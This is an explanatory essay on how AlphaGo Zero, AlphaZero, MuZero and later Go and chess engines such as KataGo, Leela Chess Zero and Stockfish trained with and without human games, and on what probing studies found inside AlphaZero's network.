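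Move 37's probability of 1 in 10,000 is less extraordinary than it sounds, because most of the 250 or so legal moves in a position are very unlikely. If 200 of them had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, people would still play one of them about once in 50 turns, usually by mistake. Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game had the same probability, and it helped him win. Move 37 is notable because it was both unlikely and good, and because AlphaGo chose it despite its low probability under AlphaGo's own model of human play.

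In the version of AlphaGo that Lee faced, the policy that guided the search and the policy that played out quick games had both learned from human records. The value network's training games came from a policy that had started by copying people. Fan Hui therefore went too far when he described AlphaGo's decisions as "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". AlphaGo could still depart from human practice because its search also estimated who would win, and a high enough estimate for a move could outweigh the probability learned from human games.

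Move 37 therefore shows that a program that starts from human games can still go beyond human moves, but not whether AlphaGo would have been stronger without those games. DeepMind tested this in 2017, after a later version called AlphaGo Master had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that a program that used no human games won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

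## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, 2017 to 2019

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took AlphaGo Zero's results as a sign that programs based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. But besides removing the human games, DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero a new network, a simpler search and a different way of learning from self-play, and any of these could have contributed to its 100–0 win.

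### How search trains the network

In the original AlphaGo, the policy learned from self-play without searching, and only from who won. AlphaGo Zero searches before each move of its training games, so it can learn something different from each position. Silver and colleagues describe the loop:

1. A single network, which starts with random weights, reads the stones on the board over the last eight positions and whose turn it is. It outputs p, a probability for every move, and v, an estimate of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).
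2. The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. The search works much as it did in AlphaGo, with p guiding the choice of moves and v evaluating each new position, but it no longer plays quick games to the end.
3. The program counts how often the search tried each move. Each move's share of the visits is its search probability, π. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random according to π, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes some random noise into p before each search, so that any move has a chance.
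4. When the game ends, the program records the winner as z: +1 in positions where the eventual winner was to move, and −1 in the others.
5. Training changes the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
6. After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

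Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. The second, summed over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search probabilities. The third multiplies ‖θ‖², the sum of the squares of the network's weights θ, by a small constant c (0.0001). It discourages large weights and so limits overfitting.

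Search can change the probabilities that the network gives to moves. Suppose a position has three moves, and the network gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10%. Suppose also that simulations average 0 through A, +0.2 through B and −0.1 through C. With AlphaGo's scoring rule and its constant of 5, the search favors A at first because of its large bonus, then visits B more and more because of its better results. After 1,600 simulations, A has about 468 visits, B 1,076 and C 56. A's score is now 5 × 0.6 × 40 / 469 = 0.26, and B's is 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 × 40 / 1,077 = 0.26, so the search is dividing its visits between them. The visit counts give search probabilities of 29% for A, 67% for B and 4% for C.

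The second term of the loss is 1.04 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.74 if p matched π. If v was 0.1 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, so training also raises v. The next search of this position can then start from move probabilities of 29%, 67% and 4%. If the average results stayed the same, that search would give B 87% of the visits.

The search can also be wrong. If the network overrates the positions that follow B, the search will favour B and the network will learn the same mistake. But B will then lead to more defeats than the network predicts, and the first term of the loss will lower v. The rules determine who won, so the result is a training signal that doesn't depend on the network's estimates.

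### The three-day and 40-day runs

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, at 0.4 seconds a move. The network had 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut that carries the input past them. It was trained with 700,000 updates of 2,048 positions each, on 64 graphics processors (GPUs). After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

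After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won the 100-game match against AlphaGo Lee, under the same time limits as in Seoul. It played on one machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs across many machines.

For the second run, DeepMind doubled the network to 40 blocks and trained it from scratch for 40 days, with 29 million games and 3.1 million updates. The developers then held a tournament at five seconds a move:

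| Program | Started from human games | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The developers included earlier games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating the ratings, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo came out unrealistically high. They also rated AlphaGo Zero's network without search, and it scored 3,055, close to AlphaGo Fan. Search therefore added more than 2,100 points, even after the network had spent 40 days learning to match its results.

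In a separate match with two hours per player, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11.

### The same network on human games and on self-play

To test the effect of human data more directly, Silver and colleagues trained another copy of the 20-block network on the human games from the KGS server. They trained it to predict the result of each game and, in place of the search probabilities, the move the person had played.

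The network trained on human games played better at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. On a collection of professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network trained for three days. Even allowing for forced moves, 49.0% is high for a network that had never seen a human game. The self-play network trained for 40 days was much stronger than the three-day one, and it matched the professional's move slightly more often, at 51.3%.

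The manuscript is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. According to the text, the human-trained network did, but in the table its error is 0.207, compared with 0.177 for the network trained by self-play for three days. By those figures, the self-play network was better at judging professional positions as well as at winning games.

Silver and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning needs only a few more hours than training on expert data and ends up much stronger. That is true of the two networks they compared, but the source of the games was not the only difference between them. There were about a thirtieth as many human games as self-play generated in three days. The developers also gave the human-trained network's value error a hundredth of its usual weight to stop the network from memorising results.

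More importantly, the human-trained network learned only by imitation, without the loop in which search improves the policy and the network learns from the improvement. The experiment therefore compares imitation with reinforcement learning. A developer with 160,000 human games would more likely train on them first and then continue with self-play, and the experiment doesn't show whether starting from those games would help or hurt.

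### AlphaGo Master as a control

The 100–0 match against AlphaGo Lee is poor evidence on this point because the two programs had such different networks. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of network design separately by training four networks on the same 2 million self-play games from an earlier run. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's layers with residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in a single network added about another 600.

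The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 1,200 points higher will score 99.9 out of 100. The better network could therefore account for a score close to 100–0 even if the human games had made no difference. The gains might have been smaller with other training data, but they are too large to ignore. Silver and Hassabis acknowledge that the other changes helped, but they mostly credit the new training algorithm, which they say is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

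Master is a much better comparison because it used the same network architecture, reinforcement-learning algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero. But its training started with supervised learning on human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features and quick playouts. In January 2017 Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, which suggests that these human contributions were at best unnecessary by the end of a long training run.

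The match doesn't show that the human games held Master back, because DeepMind removed the initial training on human games, the handcrafted features and the playouts all at once. The playouts might have weakened Master, since the result of one quickly played game adds noise to a good value estimate. The initial training on human games might have mattered least, because weeks of self-play could have erased most of what the network had copied.

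The amount of training is also uncertain. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) mention in a footnote to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that Master and AlphaGo Zero each trained for 100 times as long as AlphaZero needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee. If the footnote refers to the eight hours given in the text, each trained for about 33 days. The two runs were probably similar in length, but such a round figure can't rule out a difference of a week or two. A cleaner control would start AlphaGo Zero from the human-trained network and change nothing else.

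People still supplied AlphaGo Zero with several things:

- the rules, which the search used to generate positions, list legal moves and score finished games
- a limit of 722 moves per game
- a network that matched the grid of the board
- the fact that rotating or reflecting a position, or swapping the colours, leaves the game essentially the same
- a network design from image recognition, and search settings that the developers tuned automatically on an earlier network.

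Earlier Go programs did not let a player fill its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero did not have this restriction, so it had to learn for itself that filling them is usually a bad idea.

### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

DeepMind trained the later program, AlphaZero, separately for Go, chess and shogi. Because chess and shogi can end in draws, its value estimate was the expected result, with a draw as 0, instead of the chance of winning. It did not use the symmetries of the Go board, since chess and shogi lack them. It updated one network continuously, without the 55% test. The settings were nearly the same for all three games.

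The December 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues gives these figures:

| Game | Training games | Training time | Overtook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, a champion program, in under 2 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |

These times are short because 5,000 TPUs generated the games and another 64 trained the network. Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

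In a later version of the Go experiment, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Plaat finds this interesting because AlphaZero did not use the board's symmetries, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight versions of every training position. However, AlphaZero trained on batches twice as large. More self-play seems to have made up for the missing human knowledge of symmetry.

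#### The first match against Stockfish

In the preprint's 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, against 80,000 for AlphaZero. The result impressed grandmasters, but some of them questioned the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, set out his objections in a comment published by Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*:

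- Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to spend longer on critical positions.
- Stockfish ran on more search threads than anyone had properly tested, with too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed.
- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- The "four hours" of learning were misleading, given the hardware behind them.

Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop. But AlphaZero used the 5,000 TPUs only for training and played the match on a single machine with four. Stockfish could not use TPUs, so there was no obvious way to give the two programs equal hardware.

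#### The rematch

DeepMind answered most of these objections with a 1,000-game match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish could vary how long it spent on each move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, adds that it had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, up from one, and tables of perfect endgame play.

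AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64% to 57%, cutting its lead from about 100 Elo points to about 52. AlphaZero had also changed between the matches, so the comparison is rough, but the first match probably did exaggerate its advantage.

AlphaZero kept its advantage in further tests. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and according to Pete, Stockfish outscored it only when given 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. AlphaZero also beat a January 2018 version of Stockfish by a similar margin.

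AlphaZero also beat a Stockfish variant with an opening book, a store of prepared opening moves, although it lost more games in that match. Some of those losses came from random variation that DeepMind had added to AlphaZero's openings to avoid duplicate games. Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019) quotes Matthew Lai of DeepMind, who expected critics to find fault with any book, so the team chose one that Stockfish itself had generated.

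#### What the chess results say about human knowledge

The human contribution to Stockfish was hand-made features, such as pawn structure and king safety, and many rules for directing the search. AlphaZero replaced both at once with a learned network and a different search. Stockfish did not learn by copying human games, so these matches do not compare training with and without such games. According to the preprint, some of Stockfish's techniques would probably make AlphaZero stronger, but the developers left them out to keep to pure self-play.

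The chess results are better evidence that self-play can work without some of the conditions Tesauro thought had helped in backgammon. Chess has no dice, and a small change in a position can reverse the result. AlphaZero got variety by adding noise and choosing moves partly at random during training, and its search could look ahead to the consequences of a small change. The developers ended very long games and counted them as draws, so random play could not go on forever.

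Besides that limit, Silver and colleagues list the remaining human inputs. The search used the exact rules to simulate moves and score finished games. They encoded castling, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress in the network's input, and how pieces can move in its output. They arranged both as grids to match the board and adjusted the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

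Self-play still led AlphaZero to many of the openings people already played. During training it discovered the 12 most common human chess openings and played them frequently. In shogi it often used one of the two most common openings, but rarely the other. Researchers later studied the concepts AlphaZero's network had learned. Open-source projects repeated the training on volunteers' computers.

In *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, Silver predicts that AlphaZero with more computing power would beat its earlier self 100–0, and that this could be repeated throughout his lifetime. This is doubtful for chess, because most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If they are right, a program good enough to hold the draw will not lose every game, however strong its successor.

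### MuZero and the learned rules

AlphaZero's search still depended on the exact rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a model that the program learned. Their program, MuZero, has three parts:

1. A representation function turns the recent board positions into a set of numbers, the hidden state.
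2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. A prediction function gives move probabilities and a value for each hidden state.

To train these parts, the program takes a position from a self-play game and feeds the next five moves of that game into the dynamics function, one at a time. It then compares its predictions at each step with what the game and the search produced:

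l = Σ_{k=0}^{5} [l_r(u_k, r_k) + l_v(z_k, v_k) + l_p(π_k, p_k)] + c‖θ‖²

At step k, u_k is the actual reward and r_k the predicted one, while z_k is the final result and v_k the predicted value. π_k and p_k are the move probabilities from the search and the network, respectively. In board games, l_r and l_v are squared errors, while l_p compares the two sets of probabilities as in AlphaGo Zero. The last term again limits the size of the weights. The hidden state only has to contain what the program needs to predict rewards, results and good moves, and nothing in the loss requires it to resemble the board.

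MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, using 16 residual blocks per evaluation instead of AlphaZero's 20. Its training searches in Go took about 0.1 seconds, but the learned model worked as well as the real rules in searches of up to ten seconds. MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero's search had no simulator. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of the games.

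The Atari experiments also give some support to Marcus's argument that built-in structure, such as tree search, explains part of these programs' success. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard method that used no search. It learned more slowly than the original and finished with a much lower score. However, this comparison covers only one game, and the researchers changed the training objective as well as the search.

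MuZero received a list of the legal moves in the current position, but it looked ahead without using the rules. It learned to ignore illegal moves deeper in the search because they never occurred in its training games. In its actual games, the rules determined the position after each move and the final result. Communications of the ACM introduced an interview with Silver by describing programs that learned "without even knowing the rules", which is true of the moves MuZero considered when looking ahead but not of the games it played.

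The developers also put some knowledge of chess into the input. They extended the board history from eight positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly, since 50 moves by each side without progress can end a game. They kept AlphaZero's grid-based network and most of its search settings.

Removing the rules from the search weakened play little, if at all, but made the search harder for people to follow. Each point in AlphaZero's search tree is a board position that a chess player can examine, while each point in MuZero's tree is a set of numbers that need not correspond to any position.

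## Go and chess engines since 2018

DeepMind described how it trained AlphaGo Zero but did not release the trained network, so volunteers and other companies built their own versions. The records of these open projects help show whether learning from human games limited how strong a program could become or mainly sped up its learning, which DeepMind's matches had not settled.

AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master, which had started from human games, suggests that starting this way might limit a program's strength even after self-play begins. If so, such a program should level off below one that starts without human games. Another possibility is that human games only save time early in training, and self-play later corrects any mistakes the network learned from them. In that case, both programs should end up about equally strong.

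Evidence from the open engines mostly supports the view that human games give training a head start, but it is indirect because it doesn't come from comparing two full-length runs that differ only in their use of human games.

### A network that only imitates

In July 2024 the open-source Go project KataGo released a network trained on a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks and periods. In one position, the network predicts that a 20-kyu player, a near-beginner, will follow the opponent's last move. For a player at 9 dan, the top rank, the move it predicts as most likely is a strike at a weak point, which analysis confirms is one of the best moves.

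The network has therefore learned a good deal of expert judgement. But in the release notes, its developers compare its output to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (reading means working out the continuations), and they expect it to predict such players less accurately. Strong players choose many moves by calculation, but game records contain only the moves. An imitator that doesn't search can be weaker than the players it imitates for that reason alone. The developers also wanted this network to copy weak players' mistakes, so it doesn't show how strong the best possible imitator would be.

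### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

AlphaGo trained on a very large collection of human games, and *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that outsiders who wanted to reproduce the program had difficulty getting access to so many. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games but required far more computation. The developers of Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, estimated that repeating the original training would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so they asked volunteers to generate self-play games on their own machines.

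Facebook could afford to do the work itself. Its copy, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compares the cost of the main Go runs with that of KataGo, which he developed at the trading firm Jane Street:

| Program | Hardware for self-play | Length of run | Total |
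|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, June 2019 | About 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

Leela Zero's volunteers used many different kinds of computer, so the total computing it used can't be compared directly with KataGo's. Wu roughly estimated that Leela Zero needed at least ten times as much computing as KataGo to reach the same strength.

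During ELF's training, Facebook AI (2019) tracked how well the network predicted professionals' moves. The predictions stopped improving before 10% of the training time had passed, while the program kept getting stronger. Professional games could have helped ELF during that early period, but they would have been less useful afterwards.

Leela Zero's developers also gave it a kind of head start by adding, at various points, training data from ELF's networks, which were then stronger than its own. Wu thinks this probably sped up its learning. Leela Zero later surpassed ELF, and its last several networks were much stronger than ELF's when both programs searched the same number of positions, partly because they were twice as deep.

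### How KataGo cut the cost

KataGo started from random play and used no human games. After its 19-day run, it won 239 of 400 games against ELF's final network, with 1,600 simulations per move on each side. Wu measured what the main changes contributed by training for about two days without each of them:

| Part removed | Training time needed for the same strength |
|---|---|
| Full searches on only some turns | 1.37 times |
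| Forced exploration of unlikely moves | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling, which gives each part of the network information about the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and the final owner of each point | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and two rules about passing | 1.55 times |

The first change addresses a conflict in AlphaZero's method. The value estimate learns from one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games, but the policy learns from the search, so it needs searches long enough to improve on the network's first guess. KataGo at first ran 600 simulations on a random quarter of its turns and 100 on the others, and it trained only on the positions with the long searches. This averages 225 simulations a turn, so with the same amount of computing KataGo can play about 2.7 times as many games as a program that always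 runs 600, while collecting two-thirds as many training positions.

A network trained to predict the owner of each point gets feedback on which parts of the board it misjudged, as well as on whether it lost. Schraudolph and colleagues had used the same idea on a small board in 1994.

The Go-specific inputs restore some knowledge that AlphaGo Zero left out. They include the number of empty points next to each group of stones, which areas are safe from any attack, and which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, a long chain of forced moves. Multiplying the six factors gives a speed-up of about 9.1 times, or 5.9 times without the Go-specific part. Wu suspects that the short experiments understate the benefit and attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that the same ways of dividing up computation may not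 suit chess.

Human games also contributed to KataGo indirectly, although it was not trained on them. Before building it, Wu had trained networks on professional games, which let him find a better network design with little compute. According to the KataGo project's history, those experiments led to both global pooling and ownership prediction, the two most valuable items in his test.

### How much time human games could save

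KataGo's training runs allow a rough estimate of how much computation a head start from human games would save. The first serious run, in February 2019, lasted seven days and ended just above the level of the best humans. The June run, which lasted 19 days, passed the first run's final strength after about three and a half days. If human games could have brought a network to that strength without any GPU time, they would have saved about 18% of the June run, or at most 98 GPU-days.

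KataGo's third major run lasted 157 days and used about 6,700 GPU-days, so saving 98 GPU-days would have shortened the training by about 1.5%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that later networks took over 15,000 GPU-days, which lowers the saving to about 0.7%. These figures overstate the benefit of human games, because imitation alone would probably not take a network that far. They also assume that the network would then learn at the usual rate. But for someone with a single GPU, 98 GPU-days is more than three months, so a head start can matter a good deal.

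### Human positions for neglected openings

KataGo used no outside data for the first 117 days of its third training run. Over the next 40 days, its developers tried adding limited amounts. The largest network was rated 1,687 Elo on day 117, up 74 points in three weeks. With outside data, it was rated 1,698 on day 129, 1,680 on day 136 and 1,690 on day 145. Its rating then rose to 1,919 by the end of the run, but the developers attribute this rise to smaller training steps.

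The flat ratings might mean that the outside data didn't help, or that the network had little left to gain until the steps became smaller. There was no parallel run without the data to show which. The ratings also come from games among KataGo's own networks, and those games rarely reach the positions where the developers wanted to improve its play.

Those positions included Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a very complicated joseki (a standard sequence of moves in a corner). Self-play can neglect a sequence that a human opponent might play, because the program chooses both sides' moves. Suppose the network gives the right move a probability of 0.0001 and its top move 0.5, and all moves look equally good. After 600 simulations, 300 of them on the top move, KataGo's version of the search bonus is 1.1 × 0.5 × √600 / 301 = 0.045 for the top move and 1.1 × 0.0001 × √600 = 0.003 for the right move. The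 search therefore doesn't try the right move, and training doesn't raise its probability.

The developers therefore started some self-play games from human and other outside positions. In a few "hint" positions, they made the search look more closely at a surprising move that might be good. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* puts the share of such data at 5% to 10%. People chose where the program should look, but KataGo played every game itself and learned from its own searches and results. The developers hoped the new networks would handle unfamiliar opponents better. They warned that the networks might be slightly weaker in pure self-play because they had more kinds of position to learn.

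By January 2021 the KataGo developers had concluded that outside data was unnecessary for top-level play. It seemed to help mildly against some opponents and noticeably when analysing human games, which contain positions that self-play doesn't reach.

An earlier experiment had used human analysis more heavily. Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is often called the hardest Go problem ever composed, and strong programs had failed to solve it. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how the KataGo team trained on the problem for a week with 28 GPUs. About 70% of the self-play games started from positions in the problem, most of them partway through a variation taken either from human solutions or from KataGo's own preferred lines.

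KataGo didn't receive the human verdict on any position. Only in the last few days of training did it rediscover one of the strangest moves in the human solution, and it then proposed three new moves along the main line. The best human analysis had Black winning by three points. KataGo's new line had White winning by one or two, and early human study seemed to support the moves. Training on human variations evidently didn't limit KataGo to the human answer. The team did not test whether it would have found the new moves starting only from the original problem.

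Other researchers built programs that beat KataGo by exploiting particular misjudgements, and its developers were still correcting such weaknesses in 2025. Volunteers have continued the main training run since November 2020. By late 2026 they had contributed 106 million training games, and the project had begun generating games with transformers, the type of network used in language models.

### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

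Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, adapted Leela Zero to chess as Leela Chess Zero (Chess Programming Wiki, *Leela Chess Zero*). Volunteers again supplied the self-play games. About two months later, in April 2018, Albert Silver's *Leela Chess Zero* (ChessBase, 2018) put its strength at about 2700 Elo on good hardware. Two years later the program beat Stockfish by 106 points to 94 in a Chess.com championship final, with 19 wins, 7 losses and 174 draws.

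Stockfish then replaced its handwritten evaluation with a learned one. It kept its alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. The new evaluation is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and programmers had first used it in shogi. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square. The first layer adds up a stored list of numbers for each piece, so after an ordinary move the program can update the old sum h instead of starting again:

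h_new = h_old − w(piece on old square) + w(piece on new square)

Here w is the stored list for a piece on a particular square. With 30 pieces on the board, one subtraction and one addition replace 30 additions. This makes the network fast enough for ordinary processors. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish could still examine more than 50 million positions a second, about half its previous speed. Despite the lower speed, it gained at least 80 Elo in tests in August 2020, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

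Stockfish's developers trained its network on millions of positions that the engine had searched to a moderate depth, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in a Lichess forum thread. The network learned to predict the result of each search from the position alone. When Stockfish uses the network in a new search, it looks further ahead from estimates that already reflect some search. AlphaGo Zero's training also uses search results to improve its network's first guesses. But Stockfish's early training data still depended partly on human chess knowledge, because the searches that produced it used the handwritten evaluation.

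In June 2021 Stockfish adopted a network trained on data from Leela's volunteers (Leela Chess Zero, *The importance of open data*, 2021). For Stockfish 14, released the next month, the developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Stockfish 16 dropped the handwritten evaluation completely in 2023, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Its search is still largely designed by humans.

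This combination has been hard to beat. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), Stockfish 14 defeated Leela in the 2021 final with 19 wins, 7 losses and 74 draws, although it had learned partly from Leela's evaluations. The results since 2025 are:

- In the Season 28 final, played in 2025, Stockfish beat Leela by 57.5 points to 42.5, a lead of about 53 Elo, as reported in Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*.
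- In the Season 29 final, which ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat a newer engine called Reckless by 59 to 41. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts this as its twelfth season title in a row.
- Leela did not reach the Season 29 final, but a forum post quoted by Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, gives it an even score against Stockfish in the preceding division. Blass disregards that result because there were so few games.

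Stockfish beat Leela in the Season 18 final, which ended in July 2020, before Stockfish adopted NNUE, so the network can't explain its whole run of titles. The matches compare complete engines on different hardware, so they can't show whether Leela would gain from human games. They show that a self-taught program can supply good training data to an engine with a hand-built search, and that the resulting engine can beat that program.

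### Supervised learning from better answers

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess experiment that bears on whether supervised learning itself holds a network to the level of the players in its data. If it did, better answers to the same positions would make no difference. The researchers took 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. They ignored the players' moves and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move, about 15 billion in all. This took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor thread, or about a twentieth of a second per move.

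Transformers with up to 270 million weights learned to predict these evaluations. The network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without searching ahead. The best one reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. All the training was supervised, using games played by people and evaluations from a much stronger player.

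The result doesn't show that the network equalled Stockfish. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the experiment as an attempt to compress a search engine into a network, not to build the strongest player. A rating against humans is weak evidence of how the network would do against other engines. But the result does show that the limit comes from the quality of the training answers, not from supervised learning itself.

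Like a network trained to imitate human games, AlphaGo Zero's network learned to reproduce given answers, but many of these came from its own search and improved as the network did. Human game records don't change, so a network trained on them gets improving answers only if it goes on to train by self-play.

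## What people can read in the moves of self-taught players

Go and chess programs lost little or no strength when developers stopped training them on human games, but they could still have become harder for people to understand or begun to play less like people. Researchers have checked whether people can understand the programs by looking for familiar ideas inside AlphaZero's network and by seeing whether strong players can learn from such programs. They have checked how humanlike the programs' play is by comparing engines' moves and mistakes with people's.

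### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers had already found recognisable concepts in networks that classify images or process language, but those concepts might have come from the human-labelled pictures or human-written text the networks trained on. AlphaZero trained on no human games, so it allows a better test of whether a network can develop such concepts without human data. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues ran this test with the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

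They used a method called concept probing. A concept here is any formula that turns a chess position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8, which scores such things as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 of their own, including forks and pins. The probing worked like this:

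1. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value c of a concept in each.
2. They ran the positions through AlphaZero's network and recorded the 16,384 numbers, z, that come out of each of its 20 blocks.
3. For each block, they looked for weights w and a constant b that make the sum g = w·z + b as close as possible to c.
4. They tested the result on positions they had not used to find the weights.

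To find the weights, they minimised

(1/N) Σ (g − c)² + λ(Σ|w_i| + |b|)

where N is the number of positions. The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights, with λ setting how strongly, and pushes most of them to zero. The probe has to be this simple because a more powerful one could learn to calculate the concept by itself, which would say little about AlphaZero.

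For concepts with a range of values, the researchers scored each probe by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. An r² of 0.75 means the total squared error is a quarter of what guessing the average would give.

A probe could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position from the tenth block of AlphaZero's network with an r² above 0.75, once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and those on later blocks were more accurate. The network therefore seems to compute some of the opponent's next moves even without a search. Some concepts were barely readable, especially those about pawns. This may be partly because the probe can use only a few weights and there are many pawns on the board.

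The probe's largest overestimates of White's score can be explained by how Stockfish evaluates positions. In the top 12 cases, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish resolves unfinished exchanges through search, so its evaluation of a single position can leave out a capture that AlphaZero's network reflects.

The researchers also tested which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's value estimate. Material (the pieces each side has) began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the values that AlphaZero implicitly gave the pieces were close to those in beginners' books. Kramnik described a similar order before seeing these results. He looked at 100 games from each of three matches between earlier and later versions of the network. He thought the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material, and the later ones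 differed mainly in how well they handled attacks on the king.

A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, not that AlphaZero uses it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might also pick up something that is merely correlated with the concept.

### Openings in training and in history

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's first moves with five centuries of human games. They measured variety by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each move. White has 20 possible first moves, and an untrained network gives them all about the same probability, for an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, three runs had entropies between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven or eight moves.

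Human openings changed in the opposite direction. In recorded games from before 1800, the entropy of the first move was 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the 20th century it had risen to 1.87 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among three to four moves.

This contrast arises partly because a random network starts with all moves about equally likely, while the earliest human records are 135 games by people who already knew how to play. A better sign of independence is that separate runs settled on different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can reply with a pawn move that challenges White's bishop or with a knight move known as the Berlin defence. Two of four runs settled on the pawn move and two on the Berlin, each with a probability of 86% to 93%. Human experts long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed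 it at the top level, whereas AlphaZero adopted it early in the runs that settled on it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

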